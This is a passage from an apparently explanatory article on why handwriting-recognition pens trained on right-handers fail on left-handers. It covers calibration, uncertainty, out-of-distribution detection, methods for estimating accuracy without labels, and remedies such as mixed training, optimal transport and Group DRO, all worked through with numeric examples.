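The data from the pen are too limited to show which pattern applies to left-handers. The network tested by Ott and colleagues did better than SWAG on right-handers in all three letter tasks, but on left-handers only for lowercase letters. Two networks are too few to establish a correlation, and most of the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty from having only nine left-handed writers.

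## Does the classifier's own confidence give warning?

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, but it may not fall far enough when unfamiliar people start using the product. In the pen study, an ensemble trained only on right-handers was overconfident on left-handers' letters, with an average gap of about 24 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Confidence can still help rank answers from most to least reliable. Researchers also use it to estimate accuracy without labels, but these estimates depend on assumptions that can fail for a new group.

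### How scores become a confidence

The last layer of a neural network usually produces one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a recogniser gives "n" a score of 2, "h" a score of 1 and "r" a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. The recogniser answers "n", and its confidence is the probability of that answer, 66.5 per cent.

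This calculation does not compare the input with the training data. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 1, so no probability is left for the possibility that the signal is unlike anything in training.

Unfamiliar inputs can even raise the confidence. If the scores are weighted sums of the sensor readings, doubling every reading doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 and raises the confidence to 86.7 per cent. Tripling the readings raises it to 95.0 per cent. Someone who moves the pen more forcefully than anyone in the training data could therefore get more confident answers, whether or not those answers are right.

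### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers with 80 per cent confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

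ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here is an invented example with 100 letters and three bins.

| Bin | Letters | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| High | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 points. Overall, average confidence is 76.5 per cent and accuracy is 68 per cent, a difference of 8.5 points, because underconfidence in the low bin partly offsets overconfidence in the other two. The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so researchers need the separate bins to see whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

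The ECE also depends on how researchers choose the bins and can be substantially biased, according to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges. A low ECE doesn't show that a classifier is useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated if it gives every input the same probabilities, equal to the class frequencies. In an alphabet exercise, where each letter appears equally often, a recogniser that always answered "a" with a confidence of 1 in 26 would have an ECE of 0.

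### Overconfidence on left-handers

Klaß and colleagues measured the calibration of an ensemble of ten networks on the 52-class task. On left-handers' letters, the ensemble's expected calibration error was 24.24 points after training only on right-handers and 6.72 after training on both groups.

The ensemble trained on right-handers appears to be the one that read 33.68 per cent of the left-handers' letters correctly. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence on them was about 33.7 + 24.2 = 58 per cent. Its accuracy on right-handers was 75.51 per cent, so if it was well calibrated for them, its average confidence was roughly 18 points lower on left-handers, while its accuracy was 42 points lower. A developer watching the average confidence would have seen a drop but badly underestimated the fall in accuracy.

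The lower figure of 6.72 comes from the writer-dependent data, where the networks had trained on other letters by the same left-handed people. It therefore doesn't show how well calibrated they would be for a new left-hander.

### Disagreement and noise

An ensemble offers another kind of warning, because its networks can disagree. To measure this, researchers start with the entropy of a set of probabilities, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely:

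H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between two letters, 2 bits for four letters, and 5.7 bits for all 52.

For an ensemble, Klaß and colleagues calculate three quantities:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average probabilities.
- Aleatoric uncertainty, an estimate of the noise in the data, is the average of the networks' separate entropies.
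- Epistemic uncertainty, which measures disagreement between the networks, is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose two networks classify a letter that could be "u" or "v". If each network gives both letters a probability of 50 per cent, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one network is certain of "u" and the other of "v", the average is still 50 per cent for each letter and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's own entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement.

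Klaß and colleagues found that networks trained only on right-handers made more mistakes on left-handers' letters than networks trained on both groups, yet their total uncertainty was lower and they disagreed with each other less. The result was the same for SWAG.

A possible explanation is that networks trained on the same right-handers learn similar rules and make the same mistakes, which an ensemble can't reveal when all its members share them. Training on both groups may also make the networks less certain by exposing them to similar signals that stand for different letters. The study doesn't test either explanation. Klaß and colleagues also found that separating the two kinds of uncertainty added little, because both showed the same pairs of similar letters.

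### A ranking is not a threshold

Uncertainty was more useful for identifying which individual predictions were likely to be wrong. Klaß and colleagues divided an ensemble's predictions at an entropy of 2 bits. About 82 per cent of the more certain predictions were right, compared with about 31 per cent of the rest. A pen could use such a threshold to prompt the writer to confirm uncertain letters.

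This test almost certainly used right-handers. The caption describes the data as right-handed only and writer-dependent, and the accuracy figures support that reading. If the letters came from right-handers, 87 per cent of them must have counted as certain to give the ensemble's overall accuracy of 75.51 per cent. If they came from left-handers, only 5 per cent could have counted as certain to give its 33.68 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the ensemble's overconfidence on left-handers.

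The result therefore shows that entropy can rank the answers for familiar right-handers, but not that a 2-bit threshold gives the same accuracy for anyone else. Suppose that, for left-handers, answers with entropy below 2 bits are right 45 per cent of the time, and the rest 15 per cent. The ranking still works, because the low-entropy answers are three times as likely to be right. But a pen that accepted all of them would misread 55 per cent of those letters, instead of the 18 per cent its developer expected.

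Klaß and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold is hard to set in advance, partly because different pens and writing surfaces need different thresholds. A developer would need labelled letters from left-handers to choose a threshold for them.

### Does calibration survive a shift?

Developers can correct overconfidence on the training population with temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in the top class falls from 66.5 to 50.6 per cent. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration could get worse even as networks made fewer errors, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy.

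Developers choose the temperature T on held-out data from the training population. A single value can't correct two groups that need different corrections. If a recogniser is calibrated for right-handers but far too confident for left-handers, raising T enough to correct its confidence for left-handers makes it underconfident for right-handers.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested whether such corrections still work when the inputs change. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to the test photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion, but its ECE rose significantly as the distortion became stronger. Ensembles of ten networks were the best calibrated under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help in the same way, so the ensemble's advantage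 was not due to size alone.

Klaß and colleagues also used an ensemble of ten networks, but the good results ensembles had on distorted photographs did not carry over to left-handers. Blurring a photograph removes some of the evidence for its class, whereas a left-hander's signal may contain strong evidence for the wrong letter, which would make the networks less likely to disagree.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that current image models are typically underconfident on familiar images. Under distribution shift, they become better calibrated or slightly overconfident, while older models, such as those of 2019, become much more overconfident.

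A model's calibration can improve under shift even when its confidence falls much less than its accuracy. Suppose a model has 85 per cent accuracy and 75 per cent confidence on familiar images, and 66 per cent accuracy and 68 per cent confidence on new ones. Accuracy has fallen by 19 points and confidence by only 7, but the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 2 because the model started out underconfident. A developer still couldn't infer the size of the fall in accuracy from the change in confidence.

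Some pretrained models are also badly calibrated under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.400 for one pretrained satellite-image model on images with added cloud. Temperature scaling fitted to clear images left the error at 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the usual final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

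A language model's internal numbers may be better evidence of its mistakes than its confidence is. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on recalling which of eight tasks the prompt had paired with a given name. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from a model's internal numbers, and treated disagreement between the probe and the model as a sign of error.

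The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The disagreement score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079 on average. In six models, it kept its advantage when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of that text, without retraining the probe. But the score was not clearly better than entropy in the main test, and performance on one artificial task is weak evidence about ordinary use.

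### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A developer could try to detect unfamiliar inputs and handle them separately instead of correcting the confidence. An out-of-distribution detector has to judge each input on its own, unlike the tests for shift described earlier, which compare whole samples.

The simplest detector rejects an input if its highest softmax probability is below a threshold. Another averages the network's features for each class in the training data, then measures how far a new input's features are from the nearest average. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary.

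Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a classifier's confidence nor the distance between an input's features and those of the training data shows whether the input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that no class scores clearly above the others, which also happens with familiar but ambiguous inputs. Distant features mean that the input differs in ways the network learned to represent, but training didn't require it to represent differences that don't help separate the training classes.

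In a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. Ambiguous photographs cause the opposite mistake, in which familiar images are taken for unfamiliar ones. When the familiar images could correctly have several labels, confidence separated them from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

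Li and colleagues also set thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks, detectors based on confidence and similar scores accepted over 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images on average. In a test with pairs of sentences, such detectors accepted more than 95 per cent of the pairs from one new collection and more than 92 per cent from another, about as many as a detector that accepted 95 per cent of inputs at random.

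Accepting an unfamiliar input isn't always a mistake, though. The first of the new sentence collections uses the same three classes as the training data, so the classifier may label many of its pairs correctly. If the goal is to prevent wrong answers, rejecting the correctly labeled pairs would do harm.

The same difficulty arises with left-handed writing. A perfect detector of left-handers' signals would reject all of their lowercase letters, including the 44 per cent that the network reads correctly, but accept a right-hander's careless "u" that the network reads as "v". A detector of wrong answers would accept that 44 per cent and reject the "u", so a developer has to decide which detector to build.

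Li and colleagues argue that ensembles don't resolve this because, with unlimited training data, all the networks would learn the same rule and stop disagreeing, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Their argument assumes that enough data determines the rule for every input, but the logistic regression theorem described earlier shows that this isn't always true. Disagreement may therefore reveal some inputs outside the support of the training data, but it is less likely to reveal familiar-looking inputs with a different meaning.

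Developers can also train a network to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar examples. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, this improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of the original classes. A pen trained this way might flag left-handers' writing more often but read it less accurately.

### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

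Confidence may be unreliable for single letters, and even with a large sample of unlabelled inputs, no method can estimate the classifier's overall accuracy under every possible shift.

Suppose two groups of left-handers produce identical pen signals, but one movement always means "u" in the first group and "v" in the second. A recogniser that reads this movement as "u" is always right for the first group and always wrong for the second. An estimator of its accuracy on that movement gets the same recogniser, labelled training data and unlabelled signals in both cases, so it must give the same estimate, however many unlabelled signals there are. An estimate of 50 per cent is wrong by 50 points for both groups, and any other estimate is further off for one of them.

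Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that without restrictions on the classifier, the available data determine its accuracy on new users only if the same data also determine P(y | x) for those users. Knowing that P(y | x) is enough to build the best possible classifier for them, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as learning the new task.

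An assumption about the shift can make the problem solvable, but different assumptions give different answers. The recogniser described earlier answers "u" for 90 per cent of true "u"s and 20 per cent of true "v"s. With equal numbers of both letters, it answers "u" 55 per cent of the time and is 85 per cent accurate. Suppose it now answers "u" for 72.5 per cent of new users' letters. Suppose also that every letter is written with one of only two movements, one that gets the answer "u" and one that gets the answer "v".

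Under covariate shift, each movement keeps its old meaning. An answer of "u" is right 81.8 per cent of the time and an answer of "v" 88.9 per cent, which gives

0.725 × 81.8 + 0.275 × 88.9 = 83.8 per cent

Under label shift, the change means that three in four letters are now "u", which gives

0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 80 = 87.5 per cent

Both calculations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. The first also requires every new input to lie inside the training support. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats the two kinds of shift as separate hypotheses and doesn't conclude that P(y | x) has changed just because one reweighting method fails.

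### Counting confident answers

The simplest practical estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, which assumes that the classifier is calibrated for the new users. Garg and colleagues propose a different method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which can work even when confidence is too high or too low. It has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error on held-out labelled data from the training population.
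2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves the same share of those examples below it.
3. Count the share of new, unlabelled inputs above that threshold, and use it as the estimated accuracy.

For instance, suppose a recogniser gets eight of ten held-out letters right, with confidences of 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 55 and 40 per cent. The error is 20 per cent, so two of the ten confidences must fall below the threshold, and a threshold of 60 per cent meets that condition. If the confidences for ten new letters are 98, 93, 88, 75, 66, 58, 52, 45, 41 and 35 per cent, five are above the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 50 per cent.

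ATC counts every wrong answer from the recogniser above the threshold as right and every right answer below it as wrong. Its estimate is correct when these two kinds of mistake are equally common, so the method depends on them staying equally common in the new population. The pen ensemble's overconfidence on left-handers suggests that wrong answers above the threshold would outnumber right answers below it, which would make ATC overestimate the ensemble's accuracy.

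Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with an older method that estimates the error rate by how often two networks disagree. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. In the last four rows, each class covers many kinds of animal or object, and the new images show either the kinds seen in training or different ones.

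| Test | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images and drawings | 6.02 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.46 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.11 | 23.53 | 11.39 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 16.14 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.87 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its error was much larger for new kinds of animal or object. Those tests most closely resemble the case of a pen whose training data contained no left-handers.

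An inaccurate estimate can still give warning. If true accuracy fell from 77 to 44 per cent, an estimate 18 points too high would still show a fall to 62 per cent. That should be enough to make a developer collect some labels.

### Using agreement between networks

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use several networks and measure the agreement between pairs of them, which is the share of inputs on which both give the same answer. Measuring agreement requires no labels.

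The method builds on the pattern from the previous section, in which different models' accuracies on old and new data often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that when they do, the agreements between pairs of networks also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and apply it to accuracy:

1. Measure the agreement of many pairs of networks on held-out data and on the new inputs.
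2. Convert the agreements with Φ⁻¹, as in the formula for accuracy, and fit a straight line.
3. Check that the pairs lie close to it.
4. Put a network's held-out accuracy into the same equation to estimate its accuracy on the new inputs.

For ImageNet and its newer version, the fitted line was

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = 0.972 Φ⁻¹(old agreement) − 0.274

For a network with 76 per cent accuracy on the original images, Φ⁻¹(0.76) = 0.706. The equation turns this into 0.412, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 66 per cent on the new images. Fitting the line to true accuracies, which requires labels, gives 64 per cent. On datasets where the pattern held, the full method's average error was at most two points.

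The third step provides some protection, because agreement scattered widely on the same datasets as accuracy. For tissue images from a new hospital, R² was 0.263 for accuracy and 0.226 for agreement, so a developer without labels could have seen from the low value for agreement that the line was unreliable.

The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. This pattern has been observed in neural networks but not proved, and Baek and colleagues did not find matching lines for other types of classifier. The assumption could also fail if the networks all rely on the same cue from right-handers' writing, because they can then agree on the wrong letter, keeping agreement high while accuracy falls. Equally good networks that have learned different rules may disagree on left-handers' letters, which would reveal the problem.

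### Learning where the classifier tends to be right

Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent method, ALSA, which uses the scores before the softmax. They argue that the softmax discards useful information. For example, it gives the same probabilities for scores of 2, 1 and 0 as for 12, 11 and 10.

ALSA places a set of anchors among the possible lists of scores. Each anchor has a position a, a strength p and a number v that controls how quickly its influence fades. An input with scores z receives a total influence of

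I(z) = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−vⱼ² d(z, aⱼ)²)

where d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores. A positive influence indicates that answers with similar scores tend to be right, and a negative one that they tend to be wrong. The method converts the influence into a probability of a correct answer, 1/(1 + exp(−I)).

Liu and colleagues adjust the anchors until these probabilities fit the classifier's right and wrong answers on held-out labelled data. They then average the probabilities over the new inputs to estimate accuracy. If an input's scores are too far from every anchor, they use the probability of a correct random guess instead.

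The table compares its average errors, in percentage points, with those of ATC and COT. COT compares the softmax outputs for the two populations by finding the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, which is the idea behind the Wasserstein distance.

| Test | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, objects photographed in different settings | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
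| MNIST-M, digits on photographic backgrounds | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Amazon reviews, first subpopulation test | 5.90 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 with distortions | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100 with distortions | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| New version of ImageNet | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |

ALSA did best in the first three tests and was the only method whose error stayed below 10 points on every dataset. ATC was more accurate in the last three tests. A developer without labels for the new users can't tell which method will be more accurate for them, and the two estimates could differ by more than 30 points.

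ALSA assumes that answers with similar scores are equally likely to be right in both populations. It can adjust for a classifier that is overconfident at some scores and not at others, if this shows up in the held-out data. But if the classifier misreads a left-hander's "n" as "h", with the scores that a right-hander's "h" usually produces, ALSA will estimate that the answer is probably right, because the nearby anchors were fitted to correct readings of "h".

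## What has narrowed the gap, and at what cost?

Researchers have raised accuracy on left-handers' letters by 12 points or more, but only for people who had supplied training samples. For left-handers who had not, adding other left-handers' writing to the training data raised accuracy by only two or three points. These results help test the explanations in earlier sections, because a repair should work only if it removes a cause of the failure.

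### Adding left-handers to the training data

If the pen networks failed only because their training data had no left-handers, adding some should close most of the gap. Klaß and colleagues tried this by training on right- and left-handers together. The table gives accuracy in per cent and changes in percentage points, and each row compares the same method before and after. Left-handers are called familiar if other letters they wrote were in the mixed training data, and new if none were.

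| Test | Left-handers, right-handed training | Left-handers, mixed training | Change for left-handers | Change for right-handers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar writers, lowercase | 42.55 | 55.51 | +13.0 | −0.7 |
| Familiar writers, uppercase | 49.87 | 62.73 | +12.9 | −0.4 |
| Familiar writers, both cases | 33.68 | 45.95 | +12.3 | −0.2 |
| New writers, lowercase | 44.19 | 45.91 | +1.7 | −0.7 |
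| New writers, uppercase | 48.54 | 50.67 | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| New writers, both cases | 36.20 | 39.26 | +3.1 | −0.7 |

According to the paper's text, right-handers lost much more accuracy, 2 to 12 points, but its tables don't support this. The table it cites shows losses of 2 to 3 points and seems to be mislabelled, because its figures match the accuracy on both groups' letters pooled. For SWAG on familiar writers' lowercase letters, pooling gives 0.932 × 83.73 + 0.068 × 55.51 = 81.8 per cent, and the table has 81.85. Where the paper reports right-handers separately, their accuracy fell by less than one point, which could be chance variation between training runs.

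Mixed training therefore reduced accuracy for right-handers very little, but it mostly helped the left-handers whose writing was in the training data. This suggests that the networks mainly learned those people's habits. They may have learned little about left-handers in general because the training data included so few of them, or because their letters counted for so little in the average error. If giving those letters more weight in training still improved accuracy by only two points for left-handers outside the training data, the shortage of people would be the more likely cause.

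A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might reject the mixed networks. If 10 per cent of new users are left-handed, overall accuracy on lowercase letters falls by 0.45 points (0.1 × 1.72 − 0.9 × 0.69 = −0.45).

### Fine-tuning on one person's writing

Another approach is to start with the network trained on right-handers and train it further on one user's samples. Ott and colleagues did this separately for each left-hander, then tested each adapted network on other samples by the same person.

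Fine-tuning the whole network raised average accuracy from 33.52 to 90.53 per cent on symbols cut from equations, but only from 19.18 to 27.49 per cent on separately written symbols. On single-case letters, it lowered accuracy from about 46 per cent to 35.85 per cent for lowercase and 31.15 per cent for uppercase. The results for letters also varied widely between writers, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

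The amount of data per person probably explains much of this. Right-handers in the equations dataset supplied about 720 symbols each, or 48 for each of the 15 classes. Those in the dataset of separate symbols supplied about six per class, and most left-handers in the letter dataset supplied only four. A network trained on so few examples can fit them all and still misread new ones.

Ott and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layer. This raised accuracy on the equations data to 78.87 per cent, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement from retraining the whole network. The features learned from right-handers must therefore have kept much of the information needed to tell left-handers' symbols apart, even though the original last layer often assigned those symbols to the wrong class. On every dataset, adding a new layer after the last one gave worse results than no adaptation.

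### Moving left-handed features towards right-handed ones

Ott and colleagues propose the two-network method described earlier, which converts a left-hander's features into ones that suit the right-handed network's final layers. The conversion uses optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance, and has two steps:

1. For each class, use the training samples to find the map that moves the left-handed features onto the right-handed ones with the smallest total cost.
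2. For a new left-handed sample, whose class is unknown, apply every class's map in turn and keep the result that most resembles right-handers' features.

Step 1 matches samples so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. Suppose a single feature has values of −5 and −3 for two left-handed samples, and 2 and 4 for two right-handed ones. Moving −5 to 2 and −3 to 4 gives a total of 49 + 49 = 98. Moving −5 to 4 and −3 to 2 gives 81 + 25 = 106, so the method uses the first plan.

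The most successful version, Sinkhorn transport, adds a second term to the cost:

Σ αᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ² + ε Σ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the amount moved from left-handed sample i to right-handed sample j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The second term, weighted by ε, is smallest when each left-handed sample's share is spread over many right-handed ones. This spreading makes the map less dependent on chance matches between individual samples.

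The table gives accuracy in per cent. The transport column uses Sinkhorn with a kernel version of MMD for the comparison in step 2, the combination that Ott and colleagues recommend. The last column shows results for one network trained on left-handed data from several people and tested on other samples by the same people.

| Data | No adaptation | Fine-tuning for each writer | Transport for each writer | One left-handed network |
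|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate symbols | 19.18 | 27.49 | 85.09 | 92.00 |
| Symbols from equations | 33.52 | 90.53 | 84.03 | 92.00 |
| Lowercase letters | 45.80 | 35.85 | 83.55 | 94.70 |
| Uppercase letters | 45.97 | 31.15 | 82.25 | 91.90 |
| Both cases | 25.19 | 50.22 | 73.87 | 82.80 |

Transport did far better than fine-tuning on four of the five datasets. Fine-tuning did better only on the equations, where each person had supplied the most data. Ott and colleagues conclude that their transport method is the better choice for small datasets.

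In the last column, a single network for all the familiar left-handers scored 7 to 11 points higher than transport on every dataset. The comparison is imperfect because the transport scores are averages over separately adapted writers and the test samples may differ. Still, it suggests that pooling several left-handers' samples could be simpler and more accurate than building a separate map for each person, at least when everyone has supplied samples.

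Accuracy also appears to depend heavily on Step 2. When the researchers used the true class to choose the map, accuracy rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. This is an upper limit, not a recognition score, because each map moves a sample towards one class and choosing the correct map nearly reveals that class. In actual use, the method has to find the class by comparing features. On lowercase letters, accuracy with the same Sinkhorn maps ranged from about 52 to 85 per cent depending on the measure of similarity. A developer would need labelled samples to choose the measure, and those samples should come from people outside the final test.

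The main burden is that each user has to supply labelled writing samples for a separate adaptation, while calculating the maps for one writer took about four milliseconds. The results come from only four left-handers for the symbols and nine for the letters, and they don't cover a left-hander who starts using the pen without giving samples.

Klaß and colleagues suggest applying the transformation only when the network is uncertain about a letter. But their networks trained on right-handers were overconfident on left-handers, so this rule could leave many misread letters untransformed.

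### Giving some examples more weight

Without labelled samples from the new users, a developer can try to make the existing training data resemble them. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each training example's loss by how much more common its input is among the new users:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

weighted training error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Developers can weight each example from the training population by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is how common the input x is in training and q(x) is how common it is in use. If P(y | x) is the same in both populations and p(x) is above 0 wherever q(x) is, the weighted error of any fixed classifier is an unbiased estimate of its error on the new users. Developers can estimate the weights by training a domain classifier to predict which population an input came from. If it is trained on equal numbers of inputs from both, w(x) is the probability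 that x came from the new population divided by the probability that it came from the training population.

In the earlier example, one in ten training writers and nine in ten users bar their sevens. Giving each barred seven a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each plain one a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 makes the training data match the users' mixture, but it also makes estimates less precise. The usual formula for the effective number of weighted examples, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 123 for 1,000 training sevens.

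Weighting can't help where the training data has no examples to weight. Where it has only a few similar examples, those unusual right-handed letters may get enormous weights, so the result depends on the habits of whoever wrote them. Weighting also can't correct concept shift, because it gives more influence to labels that are wrong for the new users. Left-handed pen signals probably involve both problems.

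Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, uses known groups instead of estimated frequencies. It looks for the classifier with the lowest error on its worst-served group:

minimise over f: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ over examples in g of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and updates the classifier to reduce the weighted total loss. In the earlier example of two cues, accuracy on the worst-served group is 30 per cent with stroke direction and 85 per cent with letter shape. Group DRO therefore selects letter shape, however few left-handers the training data contains, and accuracy for right-handers falls by 13 points.

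Average accuracy can fall much less if the classifier isn't forced to choose one cue. On the Waterbirds photographs, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found that, with a strong penalty on large weights, Group DRO raised test accuracy on the worst group from 21.3 to 84.6 per cent, and average accuracy rose slightly too. With the usual weak penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent. A large network with a weak penalty can fit every training example, so no group has a high training loss for the method to reduce.

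To help left-handers, Group DRO needs training data that includes some of them and identifies them as left-handed. It could keep training from giving a small group too little weight, but it can't supply writing styles that the group's few members don't use. With nine left-handers, the network might just fit those nine more closely.

### Looking for features that both groups share

An alternative to reweighting the data is to train a network to use features that work for several populations, in the hope that they also work for a new one. One approach adds a domain classifier during training and adjusts the features until the classifier can no longer distinguish the populations. As explained earlier, this can also remove information the network needs.

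Imbert and colleagues report that they tried this adversarial approach on adults' and children's pen signals in earlier work. It let one network handle both groups, but that network did not perform as well as separate networks for each. In their newer design, the two groups share layers holding 97.3 per cent of the network's parameters, and each group has its own final layers holding 1.35 per cent. Every training batch contains equal numbers of adult and child samples so that the larger adult dataset doesn't dominate training.

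This design instead assumes that the groups share most of their movement patterns but need different final calculations, which fits what Ott and colleagues found when they retrained only the last layer. A similar network for handedness would need a way to select the right final layers, but users could simply tell the pen once which hand they write with. Training the layers for left-handers would still require enough of them to contribute data.

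Developers have reason to doubt that a specialised method will do better than careful ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many such methods on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), always testing on a population absent from training. They tuned every method under the same conditions, and none beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average. They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings, because a developer without data from the new population can't tell which settings work best there.

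Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) find in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that on most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate under shift. They argue that these benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes a misleading cue harmful, and so can't show whether a method avoids such cues. Ordinary training may therefore look better on these benchmarks than it would on a population where the cue fails.

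### Have better recognisers solved the problem?

Recognition has improved for right-handed writers who were not in the training data. Li, Hamann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Writer-Independent IMU-Based Handwriting Recognition*, report a character error rate of 7.37 per cent for such writers in the OnHW-Words500 collection, compared with 27.80 per cent in the benchmark paper by Ott and colleagues.

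Much of this gain came from ordinary training rather than a new design. Li and colleagues rebuilt the older network and trained it with their own procedure, which added artificial noise, drift and changes of speed to the signals, and its error rate fell to 17.66 per cent. They reported the best score each network reached on the test writers during training, which makes all their results somewhat optimistic and may account for part of the drop.

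They also rescaled each sensor stream separately within every recording, to reduce the influence of pen angle and pressure. This matters for left-handers because subtracting each recording's average removes the constant offset between a pen that leans right and one that leans left. But it can't remove every effect of the writing hand, since a wrist that rolls the opposite way still produces gyroscope readings with the opposite sign. In a test of the network's components, adding a similar normalisation inside the network reduced the error rate from 18.15 to 15.60 per cent.

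Nobody can tell from the published results whether any of this helped left-handers. The 7.37 per cent figure, like the same group's 2026 results, covers only the right-handers in the collection, which the abstract doesn't mention. Li and colleagues left out the left-handed part because it has only 1,000 samples and one split into training and test data.

For their private data, Li and colleagues recruited 520 people, including left-handers, and balanced age and handedness between the training and test sets. The error rate for words by new writers was 9.44 per cent, but they don't report it separately for left- and right-handers. If left-handers produced a tenth of the text, that average could reflect either equal rates or rates of about 7 per cent for right-handers and 30 per cent for left-handers. If a tenth of the participants were left-handed, there would be about 50 of them, many more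 than in the earlier pen studies, so calculating the two rates separately could be very informative.

Li and colleagues did report results by age, which show that better recognition doesn't necessarily narrow a gap. The table gives character error rates (%) on children's words for their larger network and for CLDNN, an earlier pen recogniser.

| Network | Trained on children | Trained on adults | Difference (points) |
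|---|---|---|---|
| CLDNN | 28.78 | 44.67 | 15.9 |
| Larger network by Li and colleagues | 15.00 | 35.86 | 20.9 |

The newer network made fewer mistakes on children's writing whether it was trained on adults' or children's samples, but the disadvantage of training on adults' samples grew by five points. A shortage of data can't explain this disadvantage, because there were nearly twice as many adult samples as child samples.

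Training one network on adults, children and teenagers together worked much better, with an error rate of 9.44 per cent. Networks trained and tested on a single age group had error rates of 10.98 per cent for adults and 15.00 per cent for children, or about 12.4 per cent on average, weighted by number of samples. Even if the combined network had made no mistakes on the teenagers, who supplied about a tenth of the samples, its average for adults and children would be about 10.5 per cent, so at least one of those two groups must have benefited from the mixture.

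This contrasts with the small gain for new left-handers in the tests by Klaß and colleagues. Children supplied 7,762 words to the age comparison, whereas the left-handed letters came from nine people. Mixed training may therefore work well for left-handers too, once researchers recruit enough of them. That is a guess until someone tests it, since a difference in age may be easier to learn than a difference in handedness.

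### Checks before release

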